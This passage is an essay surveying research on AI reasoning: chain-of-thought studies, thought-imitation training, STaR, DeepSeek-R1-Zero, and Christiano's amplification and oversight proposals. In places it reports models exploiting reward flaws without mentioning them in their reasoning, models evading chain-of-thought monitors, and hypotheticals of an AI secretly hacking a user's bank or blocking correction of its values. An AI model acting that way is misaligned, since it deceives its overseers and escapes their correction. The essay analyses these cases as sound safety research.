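The 36.3-point drop is between two different models, so the reasoning may not explain all of it. But GPT-4o also did worse on that task when it wrote a chain of thought.

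The other three tasks were spotting contradictions between statements, judging how far a glass can tilt before it spills, and choosing among apartments with many features. In these, writing out the reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes made no consistent difference. Liu and colleagues attribute some of these results to differences between people and models. For instance, someone comparing apartments may lose track of the features while thinking about them, whereas a model has the whole list in its context.

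These models are now old, and the closest later studies use different tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that longer reasoning helped models work out what a speaker really meant, but hurt them on some trick questions and on everyday physics, where it led them to abandon a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models that reasoned for longer failed more often on questions about what other people believe or intend. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved their answers, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of the failures, though the models may also have reasoned for longer about harder questions.

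Newer models can still do better without a chain of thought on some tasks, much as people sometimes do better without thinking aloud, but the reasons may be unrelated. A person who describes a face may afterwards remember the description instead of the face. A model that describes a picture still has the picture, and if it gets the answer wrong, it may have relied too much on what it wrote.

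## Attempts to write down or infer the missing thoughts

When Jin and colleagues gave models the private notes of chatbot users, the models got better at predicting what those users would write next. Few people write such notes unless asked. A developer who wants more of this material can pay people to record their thoughts, or have a model guess the thoughts behind existing text. Another option is to let a model develop its own reasoning instead of imitating human thoughts.

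### Paying writers to record their thoughts

In November 2021 MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, meant to test whether a language model becomes easier to understand if it learns to write out its thoughts. The project used text adventures, in which a player types what their character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI wanted writers to produce these stories along with the dungeon master's thoughts.

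In MIRI's sample, the player's character hears a shout on the way to breakfast at a magical academy. Before writing the next line, the dungeon master thinks that the shout comes from a fire mage called Morven, who has just found a zombie. The character's roommate knows Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry about fire. The player sees only the roommate's remark that he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. Other thoughts are about how to tell the story, such as how much background the player needs at the start.

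Each story was to have about 1,000 steps, with about 250 words of thought for every 50 words the player saw. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million to anyone who could produce a further hundred. It estimated that a hundred stories would take 20 author-years. Yudkowsky or people he appointed would decide which stories were good enough. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on an AI having readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether current systems could work that way.

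MIRI required that the thoughts help construct the text rather than explain it afterwards. This ruled out the sort of commentary that Tal supposedly made up after his games. It also suited the planned model, which would write a thought and then use it to write the story, so that someone could change the thought and see whether the story changed.

But a thought placed first on the page may not have come first in the writer's head. A writer could think of the roommate's line, then compose thoughts that lead up to it, and a reviewer would have trouble telling the difference. The thoughts also left things out. In another of MIRI's examples, the writer decides in the thoughts only that a magical creature will appear, then makes it a centaur in the story. MIRI told writers that they needn't justify every such detail. The project therefore asked for a careful demonstration of how a dungeon master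 could think, which would contain some of the writer's unsaid reasoning and probably none of the reasoning that the writer couldn't report.

MIRI stopped recruiting writers on 12 October 2023 and almost certainly closed the project on 31 May 2024. The project's page gives the year of closure as 2023, but that is before recruitment stopped. The original announcement gives 2024, and MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported the closure that month. According to the newsletter, MIRI had hoped to get a new type of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it. Neither happened, and the field moved on in the meantime. The outcome is evidence that detailed records of thought are slow and expensive to make, but it is only weak evidence about how useful they would have been.

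### Thoughts that really did produce the actions

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, tested a similar idea with thoughts that a computer could supply for free. They trained an agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms, to follow instructions such as putting a ball next to a box. At each step the agent writes a thought, for example "open red door to explore", and then chooses an action with that thought as one of its inputs. Its loss at each step is

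−α log p(thought | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log p(action | mission, observations, thought)

The first term, weighted by α, penalises the agent for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's thought. Hu and Clune set α to 2. The second term is ordinary imitation of actions.

The agent learned faster and ended up performing better than one that imitated only actions. It also beat an agent of almost the same design that had no thoughts to imitate, so the advantage did not come from having more parameters. Its lead grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks. When Hu and Clune replaced its thoughts with the demonstrator's, it succeeded almost every time even on the hardest tasks, which shows that the thoughts affected its actions. In three tests they forbade a particular act, such as touching anything red, and prevented nearly every violation by halting the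 agent when its thoughts included a plan to commit one.

Hu and Clune made a million demonstrations using a hand-written program, included in BabyAI, that can solve every task. They used fixed rules to translate the program's internal states into English. Each thought was the actual reason for the action that followed, so the record was far more accurate than one a person could produce by thinking aloud.

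Hu and Clune hope that developers will eventually use videos of people talking while they play games or do other tasks. To imitate irrelevant chatter, such as requests to subscribe to a channel, they inserted some random thoughts and actions into the demonstrations. Random interruptions are a milder problem than a surgeon who doesn't mention half the steps or a shopper who gives the wrong reason for choosing a pair of stockings. The experiment shows how much a learner can gain from a nearly perfect account of someone's reasoning, but it might gain much less from a human's account.

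An early version of Hu and Clune's agent trained only on the program's correct thoughts, so it never practised recovering from a wrong one. In tests it sometimes had a wrong thought and then went back and forth between bad plans. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually making the agent rely on its own thoughts during training. When people tidy up their reasoning before publishing it, they also leave out examples of recovering from wrong thoughts.

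### Guessing the thoughts behind existing text

Far more text exists than anyone could annotate by hand. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, therefore had a model supply the thoughts. They treat a passage X as the product of a latent thought Z, a thought that they assume lies behind the passage but that nobody wrote down:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

Here p(Z) is the probability of having the thought Z, given the text so far, and p(X | Z) is the probability that someone with that thought would write the passage X. Ordinary training raises the probability of the passage alone. Ruan and colleagues train a model on the thought and the passage together.

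They cut web pages into chunks of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the background knowledge and reasoning missing from each. In about half of the training examples, they put this "thought" before the chunk, which teaches the model to think before writing. In the other half they put it after the chunk, which teaches the model to infer a thought (Z) from a text (X). The inferring model is written q(Z | X).

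The model they trained, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters and had not specialised in mathematics. The table gives its scores on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems) after further training on mathematical web pages. Each version had a training budget of 8 billion tokens.

| Further training on | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
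| 8 billion tokens of web pages, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini is much more capable than TinyLlama, so TinyLlama may have improved partly by learning from a better model. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, and they helped less. This suggests that learning from a better model doesn't explain all of the improvement.

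A stronger test is whether a model can improve with thoughts it has written itself. Ruan and colleagues gave TinyLlama a start with a smaller set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then had it write four candidate thoughts for each chunk of new text. Each candidate gets a weight:

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The procedure then picks one of the four at random, with probabilities in proportion to their weights. For example, a proof might go straight from "n² is even" to "n is even". One candidate thought is that odd numbers have odd squares. Suppose its probability p(Z) is 0.02, the chance that it leads to the text is 0.5, and the probability q that the model proposes it is 0.1. Its weight is 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.1. A vaguer candidate, that both statements are about even numbers, might have a p(Z) of 0.04, a 0.1 chance of leading to the text, and a q of 0.2. Its weight is then 0.02. If these were the only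 two candidates, the procedure would pick the more useful thought, the one about odd squares, five times out of six. Dividing by q stops a thought from being picked just because the model proposes it often.

A new model then trains on the chosen thoughts and writes better ones, and the cycle repeats. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and choosing among more candidates helped. The resulting models beat models trained for the same number of tokens on the web pages alone. On GSM8K, scores fell from round to round when the model was given only a few worked examples, though they stayed above those of models trained without thoughts. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text weakened the model's ability to handle ordinary language. They tested the method only with a small model and mostly mathematical pages.

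### Why a useful thought need not be the author's

Suppose someone writes "17 × 24 = 408" and nothing else. They may have added 340 and 68, or subtracted 17 from 425. Both thoughts lead to 408, so the probability of the text given the thought, p(X | Z), is the same for each. The model's inference then depends entirely on p(Z), which it learned from what other people have written. If textbooks mostly show 340 + 68, the model will usually infer that, even when the author subtracted.

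Drawing more candidates doesn't solve this. With enough of them, the procedure picks thoughts in proportion to the probability the model assigns them given the text, and those probabilities can be wrong about what the author thought. This hardly matters for learning mathematics, because a student who fills in a valid step of a terse proof has learned something whether or not the author took the same step. It matters more to someone who wants the model to share the author's way of judging.

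Inferred thoughts also can't restore a missing fact, such as the sign that the doctor in the earlier example never recorded. A model that sees "prescribed A" can correctly infer that the patient had some sign calling for A. But with a new patient, it has to produce the thought before the prescription, so it would still have to guess whether the patient has the sign. Its prescriptions would come with reasons but would be no more accurate.

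Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, tried harder to make the thoughts sound human. They had the model Gemma2-9B-it add thoughts to 150,000 scientific and mathematical texts and 150,000 extracts from American court opinions. They asked it to include recalled background, decisions, self-checks, and expressions such as "Hmm" and "Aha!". They then trained a related model, Gemma2-9B, on the texts with and without these thoughts and tested it on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

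Without further training, the model scored 65.8%. Training on the scientific texts alone raised this to 67.3%, and adding thoughts to them raised it to 69.1%. With the legal texts, the scores were 66.7% without thoughts and 68.1% with them. Adding thoughts to the legal texts improved results even on science questions, from 66.2% to 68.3%. Thoughts helped most on questions that another model had rated very hard. Gemma2-9B-it, which wrote the thoughts, is the same size as the model it helped, so these gains did not require a much larger teacher. But it had already been trained to follow instructions, and the other model may have picked up some of the benefits of that training from its thoughts.

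One of the texts is a lemma in algebra whose entire proof is a remark that it is immediate from the definitions. The invented thought before it is several paragraphs long and includes a "Hmm", a "Wait", and a step that uses the wrong one of three nested number systems. A mathematician who called the proof immediate probably had no such monologue. Ryle would say there may have been no hidden sentence to recover. The invented thought can still be good practice for a model that finds the lemma difficult.

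### Reasoning learned from right answers

If the thoughts don't have to be anyone's, a developer can judge them by whether they lead to correct answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a handful of worked examples (ten, for a test of common sense). The method goes as follows:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set that has answers but no reasoning.
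2. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For questions the model got wrong, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.
4. They train the original model on everything they have kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The third step lets the model learn from questions it can't yet solve. But in that step the model explains an answer it already has and then trains as if it had reasoned its way there, which MIRI wanted to avoid.

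On the common-sense test, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it imitated the ten examples and 60.0% after training to give answers directly. STaR training brought it to 68.8% without the third step and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a model about 30 times as large that gave answers directly. On GSM8K, STaR raised the score from 5.8% to 10.7%. Volunteers who compared explanations of the same answers preferred STaR's to ones that people had written for an earlier dataset. Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to get people to write good explanations, not that the model reasons as well as a person.

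A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, especially on a test with five options, where guessing succeeds a fifth of the time. Some explanations the method kept merely asserted that the right option fitted the question. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, this approach also often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training used no worked examples of how a person would reason. The reward depended only on whether the model got the right answer and put its reasoning in the required place. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the version published in *Nature*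 (an earlier preprint gave 71.0%). During training, its reasoning grew longer, and it began to go back and check earlier steps.

DeepSeek's researchers argue that making a model copy human reasoning limits it to what the examples can teach and keeps it from finding better methods that people don't use. R1-Zero's results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the researchers didn't compare R1-Zero with a model trained on an equally large set of excellent human reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To train DeepSeek-R1, the model they released for general use, the researchers added examples of readable reasoning. They also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance.

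R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaZero, which began with random moves, but R1-Zero began with a model that had already learned to predict trillions of tokens of text, including many worked solutions by people and probably some by other AIs. The model could therefore solve some AIME problems before reinforcement learning started. Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it also already wrote remarks reconsidering its own work. Zelikman and colleagues report that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, got too few answers right for STaR to work, even on arithmetic. Rewards can select and extend ways of reasoning that a model already has some chance of producing, and so far that chance has come from imitating people.

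### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Reasoning that a model learned from rewards often still looks human, so readers may assume that each step influences later ones in the way it appears to. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps matter. They used reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 school mathematics problems, deleting one sentence at a time and having the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

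They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions, each of which asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than on Qwen-3's (21%).

One of Levy and colleagues' examples shows why the task was so hard and why the result is weaker than it sounds. The question is about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. Deleting the sentence with the number changes little, because the model can still find the number in the question. Deleting the "Hmm"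 sentence makes the model continue differently, starting with what it should work out first. The test therefore identifies sentences that steer what the model writes next, which may not be the ones containing the information it needs. It also doesn't measure whether the final answer would change.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested more directly whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Nisbett and Wilson used the same method with word pairs and detergents, but a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without the hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained models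 on tasks with a flaw that let them earn the reward without doing the tasks properly. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

A hint can sway a model's answer without any written step, just as the position of the stockings swayed shoppers who never thought about it. But a model may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down intermediate results. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) made this point in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, the models they tested could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions from people.

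## Amplification and the abilities lost when a task is split

Imitating people, with or without their thoughts, does little to help a model answer questions that no person can answer. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a way for models to exceed human ability while still learning from people. A person works on a hard question with help from copies of a model, and a new model learns to imitate the result. The scheme depends on dividing questions into parts, so it may lose any ability that a person can use only on a whole question.

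### How amplification and distillation work

Christiano gives the example of asking whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. Suppose a model, A, can only answer "I don't know" to this question. A person can ask it smaller questions. The person learns from A's answers that solubility is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

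Christiano calls the person working with copies of A the amplification of A, and writes it A⁺. The whole scheme goes like this:

1. Start with a model A that can answer simple questions.
2. Have a person answer harder questions by putting smaller ones to as many copies of A as they need.
3. Train a new model to give the answers that the person and the copies reached together. This step is distillation.
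4. Put the new model in the place of A, and repeat.

Distillation can use either imitation or reinforcement learning in which A⁺ judges the new model's attempts. Distillation matters because A⁺ is slow. In Christiano's illustration, A takes a second to run and A⁺ may take a day. Without distillation, the number of people needed would also multiply at each level. If each person put one question to each of ten helpers, and each helper did the same, six levels of helpers would require over a million people. With distillation, training needs only a person and the current model.

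The process can start without a model. In the first round, a person answers alone. In the second, the person consults models that imitate a person answering alone, and in the third, models that imitate a person who had such help. If the rounds went on forever and every distillation were perfect, the result would be HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a person who can put questions to copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. Nobody could run HCH, but it shows a limit of amplification. If copies of a person can't do a task together, however many there are and however they organise themselves, amplification can't teach a model to do it.

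OpenAI presented iterated amplification as a source of training signals for tasks too complicated for a person to do or judge, such as designing a transit system or managing every detail of a large network's security. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) still lists it among the main techniques for keeping advanced AI under control. The paper's calculations, however, are about oversight with several levels of overseers. In its numerical examples, this oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The calculations suggest that adding levels doesn't guarantee control, but they don't address what a group loses by splitting a task.

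### Why each copy should see very little

In one version of the scheme, the person can read long documents and think about them for up to a day. William Saunders's guide *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls this high-bandwidth oversight. This version is easier to picture and lets people use most of what they know. Christiano came to prefer low-bandwidth oversight, in which each copy sees only a very small piece of a task.

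Christiano explains why in *Universality and security amplification*. Some messages might turn a cooperative person against the task, for example a clever argument that they ought to sabotage it. He calls such a message an attack. A large group can cope with a member who goes wrong at random one day in a million, because the others will almost certainly be fine. But if ten copies of a person read the same attack, they will all become saboteurs.

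Christiano's remedy is to divide every question into pieces too small to contain an attack. Developers could check whether the pieces are small enough by trying queries themselves. One person trying a new query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would test about 200,000 a year, and ten people would test two million. If they look for trouble instead of choosing at random, he expects them to find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often, so their work could replace a test of 100 million random queries. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million queries would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

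Saunders worked out how much a copy could read within these limits. With 10⁸ possible inputs, a copy could receive any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and with 10³⁰ it could receive seven. Ordinary English is more predictable than a random list of words, so the same limits allow about 10 to 38 words of it. For a picture, they allow 6 to 24 pixels in sixteen shades of grey. In principle, developers could record what the person does with every possible input and replace the person with the resulting table. Saunders advises that anyone who doubts that a huge arrangement of such tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

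Copies can pass on material they haven't read. One copy might have to decide whether an event caused the Great Depression when the event's description is stored elsewhere. It asks when the event happened, and a second copy opens the description and finds the date. The second copy doesn't know whether the date is for a question about the Great Depression or the Spanish flu.

This loss of context is part of what makes the pieces simpler. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

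k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random, sometimes by breaking down other questions, would come up with Q. A subquestion that could have come from many different questions is more probable, and so has a lower k. If each question produces 16 subquestions, they are guaranteed to be simpler as long as nobody who sees one of them could guess the original with more than a 1-in-32 chance. Christiano expects that someone will find a better definition. But his reasoning shows why low-bandwidth oversight conflicts with some human skills. The copies are safer because they see less context, and a person may need that context to use what they know.

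### The translator who never sees a sentence

Christiano credits the computer engineer Wei Dai with an example of such a skill. A translator has learned from many sentences and their translations, but can't access that knowledge by introspection. They can use it only by reading a sentence and translating it, so if each copy sees only part of a sentence, no copy can use what the translator learned. For example, a French speaker who reads "il pleut des cordes" knows at once that it's pouring, but copies who see one word each may translate it as "it's raining ropes."

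Christiano accepts this and proposes to keep breaking tasks down anyway. He expects translations to get worse. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He calls the person in this arrangement an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that the problem goes well beyond translation. Someone who divides up a request has to understand it, know how to carry it out, and do so in a way that helps the person who made it. People can't fully report how they do any of this. For example, a sentence may have two meanings, but a reader with a shallow grasp of the language often notices only one. A system made of such readers would take requests too literally, and none of the readers would notice.

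Being helpful may be harder still to divide. Dai describes roughly how he does it: he forms a picture of the user from what he knows about them and about people in general, uses it to work out what the request means, and then looks for an action that balances the request, the user's values, and the need to keep the user in control. Each step depends on judgement that he can't observe. Dai imagines asking an AI to make him some money, and the AI secretly hacking into his bank because it hasn't learned that he would object.

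Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and that he expected a competent system to avoid it in such an easy case. He distinguished misjudging what the user wants from trying to stop the user from correcting the mistake. The AI would be trying to stop the correction if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise object. Christiano calls a system "corrigible" if it never does this, and he wanted amplification to guarantee corrigibility, not good judgement in general. He agreed that a small core of reasoning couldn't reliably detect ambiguities, but hoped that the system would get better at this with each round. Dai answered that until it had improved enough, the system would have to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant.

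Christiano's distinction makes the goal more modest, but it may not remove the need for unreportable knowledge. An assistant may leave something out of a report to spare the user a boring detail or to keep them from objecting, and someone has to understand that user to tell which.

Christiano himself gives an example in which splitting a task goes wrong even though each part looks harmless. One copy asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to that description. The description will inevitably contain errors, and the behaviour that best satisfies it may include preventing the user from changing it. A person who considered both questions together might notice the problem, but Christiano thinks they would first need to learn which kinds of optimisation to avoid.

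### A function that no group can compute

Christiano's 2016 proposal already contained a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose a person's brain holds a function that gives a 0 or a 1 for every string of 0s and 1s. The values follow no pattern, as if set by coin tosses. The only way to learn a value is to read the string to the person, at one bit per second, and wait for the answer. A copy of the person that works for only N seconds can take in at most N bits.

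Suppose N is 3. There are 14 strings of length 3 or less (two of length 1, four of length 2 and eight of length 3), and a group of copies can find all their values. But the value of each of the 16 strings of length 4 came from a separate coin toss, so knowing the other 14 values leaves all 65,536 ways of filling in these 16 equally likely. One person who could listen for a fourth second would get every answer right, whereas the group can only guess, and it will be right half the time however many copies it has and however well they cooperate.

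Raising the limit only moves the problem to longer strings. For any limit, there are two more strings exactly one bit over it than there are shorter strings in total.

A person's inability to explain how they do a task doesn't by itself prevent the task from being split. Suppose someone can hear whether a string contains an odd number of 1s but has no idea how. They answer 1 for odd and 0 for even. To deal with 1011, the group gives 10 to one copy of this person, who answers 1, and 11 to another, who answers 0. A third copy receives those answers as the string 10 and answers 1. This is correct, since 1011 contains three 1s, and no copy saw more than two bits.

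The group could even discover this method from short strings. For every three-bit string, the person gives the same answer as if they had answered for the first two bits and then combined that answer with the third. A random function would pass this check on all eight strings only once in 256 times. Passing doesn't prove that the method works for four bits, but it gives the group good grounds to extrapolate.

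Real abilities are probably somewhere between these two cases. Copies can translate most sentences on a page separately and lose little, but a pronoun may refer to something three paragraphs back, and an idiom makes no sense when translated word by word. Christiano's function shows that some abilities could be impossible to divide, but not that any particular human ability is.

Christiano says the importance of losing f depends on what it contains. If it contains meaningless random bits, any other random bits would do as well. If it contains details of the person's values, the AI could still know that people want to avoid anything terrible and to stay in control of their machines, and it could learn the details later. The worst case is that f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without that information might lose out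 to a less safe competitor that has it.

### Whether the group can relearn what it lost

Christiano's main reply to Dai is that knowledge of French also exists outside the translator's head, in books, dictionaries and bilingual people. The amplified system can start without knowing French, as long as it has a good way of learning from such sources. It can store what it learns in a form as rich as anything an ordinary trained model would have. So for Christiano, the important question is whether enough copies of a person who had never learned French could still become arbitrarily capable with the right data, or whether they would get stuck. He calls a starting point that doesn't get stuck "universal".

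A group needn't relearn a lost ability the way humans do it. Christiano thinks a group could recognise a cat in a picture even if each copy sees at most one pixel. The claim that the picture shows a cat rests on the claim that it has pointed ears, which rests on the claim that two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and so on down to the pixels. He based this on three rounds of a game in which two people argued about a picture this way, which is weak evidence. If this method works, the group would recover what a person's eyes can do without anyone reporting how they see.

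Yudkowsky's counterexample is about invention. In the 2018 critique that MIRI published, he imagined copies of someone who starts with arithmetic, can reach algebra by the end of a day, and is then switched off. He asked how they would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training can go faster if it takes into account how the slope of the loss itself changes. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of these changes, the Hessian H, has a trillion entries. The method avoids writing out the table by calculating only its effect in a chosen direction v:

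Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)) / ε

Here ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss at the parameters θ, and ε is a small number. Yudkowsky chose the method because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain it to someone without calculus. Acceleration gives people a feel for second derivatives, but nothing similar would let them use this method in a design.

Christiano had posed a similar puzzle himself. Copies of a person who has never encountered calculus have to write a good textbook on general relativity, and each copy lasts a day. None of them will understand the theory, but together they must explain it correctly. He said this sounded like a hard problem.

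He later answered that people can distribute anything they can formalise. One copy can check that a line of algebra follows from the line before, while another replaces a symbol with its definition. On this view, intuition only helps people reach conclusions faster than formal steps would. The group can replace a flash of insight with a search through many candidate ideas, as long as it can tell which ones are good.

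This is convincing for checking a derivation that someone has already written. Finding one is much harder without intuition. If each line could continue in 20 ways, there are about ten trillion possible derivations of ten lines. Christiano can tolerate a lot of wasted search, because nobody runs the full group and distillation is supposed to shorten the work at each round. But he also warns that a large search may turn up an idea that fools the copies who evaluate it. The group then has to divide up the evaluation safely, and whether it can is the original question again.

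Another participant in these discussions doubted that short-lived workers could use each other's results. A scientist might need a week to absorb what earlier copies had found, and be switched off before adding anything. Christiano proposed distributing the knowledge among many copies so that none would have to absorb it all, but said it was an open question whether this would work.

Yudkowsky also worried about what would happen if the group succeeded. He called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following rules. The replies may be excellent, but the person couldn't use them to order the food he likes. Similarly, honest workers who each handle a few symbols can't tell whether the design they're contributing to will be used for good or evil.

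Christiano agreed that honest parts don't guarantee an honest whole. He argued that systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures, so he would start with agents that have no harmful pressures and make them more capable without introducing any. This may be possible, but people are comfortable with the idea of a thousand careful humans working together because they expect those humans to use their unspoken good sense. Less of that good sense goes into the work as the steps become smaller and more formal.

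Dai also found it unclear why, if people only carry out explicit instructions on tiny inputs, developers shouldn't program those instructions into a computer. Christiano gave two reasons to keep the scheme. The explicit procedure might work but be hopelessly slow, and amplification could turn it into a fast model. People could also contribute more than hand-written rules, even with small inputs. Saunders still concluded that nobody should describe the low-bandwidth version as AI learning to reason from humans, because people would have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn that. Christiano estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core of reasoning that people explicitly understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from people.

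Dai also questioned relearning itself. To find out what being helpful means, the system would have to consult people outside it. If it shows them whole situations, it may expose them to an attack and then learn from people the attack has corrupted. If it shows them small pieces, they can't use their knowledge of whole situations, which is what the system needs from them.

A person's way of learning may also be impossible to divide. Dai pointed out that people learn about each other's values partly through changes in their brains that nobody understands. A group of copies would have to improvise a replacement for this process, and the replacement might be worse. This is a serious objection to the idea that only the ceiling matters, because a group that lost its French would need the ability to learn in order to regain it, and it could lose that ability in the same way.

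Christiano called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive" objection. He expected theory and experiments to show whether the approach works before anyone builds very powerful AI.

His reply seems strongest for subjects like French. Libraries contain plenty of French text, and a machine can learn from it without exposing anyone to a dangerous message. The reply is weaker for what a particular user would regard as a betrayal. Much of that may never have been written down, and the user may not know it themselves until they see the whole situation.

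### Relearning through notes that people can judge

In 2020 Christiano proposed a more detailed way for people to learn from more data than any of them could read. He called it "learning the prior", where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained it in 2021 under the name "imitative generalisation".

In Barnes's example, developers have photographs of dogs labelled by breed, and want to label a second set. In the first set every husky happens to be standing on snow. In the second set some are on grass. A network trained in the usual way may learn that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky, and then mislabel the huskies on grass. The people available to help don't know the breeds, but they would find that a silly definition of a husky. The method uses their reaction:

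1. A search produces candidate notes, Z, on how to tell the breeds apart. One version describes a husky as a big fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. Another mentions only the white pixels.
2. People judge how plausible the notes are in themselves. This gives P(Z).
3. People look at a labelled photograph and judge how likely its label would be if the notes were true. This gives P(y | x, Z) for a photograph x and a label y.
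4. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgement, so that the search can compare far more notes than people could read. It picks the notes with the highest value of log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z).
5. People use the chosen notes to label a random sample of the second set, and a final model learns to imitate them.

People generalise from snow to grass, using notes that summarise the first set. The final model doesn't have to, because it trains on examples from the second set.

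Under the formula, a better fit to the data can outweigh people's sense of what is plausible. Suppose people find the fluffy-dog notes a thousand times as plausible as the white-pixel notes, which gives the fluffy-dog notes an advantage of log 1000, or about 6.9. Suppose also that there are 1,000 photographs, and that the white-pixel notes give each correct label a probability of 0.99 while the fluffy-dog notes give it 0.98. The white-pixel notes then gain about 10.2 from the data and are chosen. People's common sense helps only if they hold it strongly enough, or if the better notes fit the data nearly as well as the worse ones.

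The method can use reasoning that people can't report. Nobody has to explain why the white-pixel rule is silly, just as English speakers don't have to explain why "she explained me the problem" sounds wrong. Each person also sees the whole photograph, so they can recognise a fluffy dog without dividing the image into pixels.

However, the method has to store what it learns from the data in the notes, and some skills are hard to put into words. Christiano pointed out that in this basic form the predictions wouldn't even match those of a person who had spent years practising on the same data. Ryle's weak chess player had a similar problem with maxims. Barnes thought dog breeds were probably much harder to describe in words than to teach with examples, and she was unsure whether any text could explain protein folding to a person. For translating French, the notes would be something like a grammar,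 a dictionary and a very long list of idioms. Someone who knew no French and worked from these would be slow and would probably still miss things a native speaker notices immediately.

### When the notes are too long to read

The notes might have to contain everything an ordinary neural network would learn in order to perform as well as one. Christiano imagined a library of books, or a text trillions of words long, that another model would produce piece by piece on request. People would consult it with the help of amplification or debate.

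*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why this is easier for one half of the method than for the other. To label a photograph, a person needs only the notes about dogs that look like the one in front of them. But to judge how plausible the whole library is, they need to know how its parts fit together. Suppose three pages say that Ann is taller than Bob, that Bob is taller than Cat, and that Cat is taller than Ann. Any two of these pages are consistent, so a person who can compare only two pages at a time will approve every pair. All three can't be true. The rules of probability say the same thing more generally:

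P(Z) = P(Z₁) · P(Z₂ | Z₁) · P(Z₃ | Z₁, Z₂) · …

The plausibility of each part depends on every part before it, so by the end somebody has to take the whole library into account.

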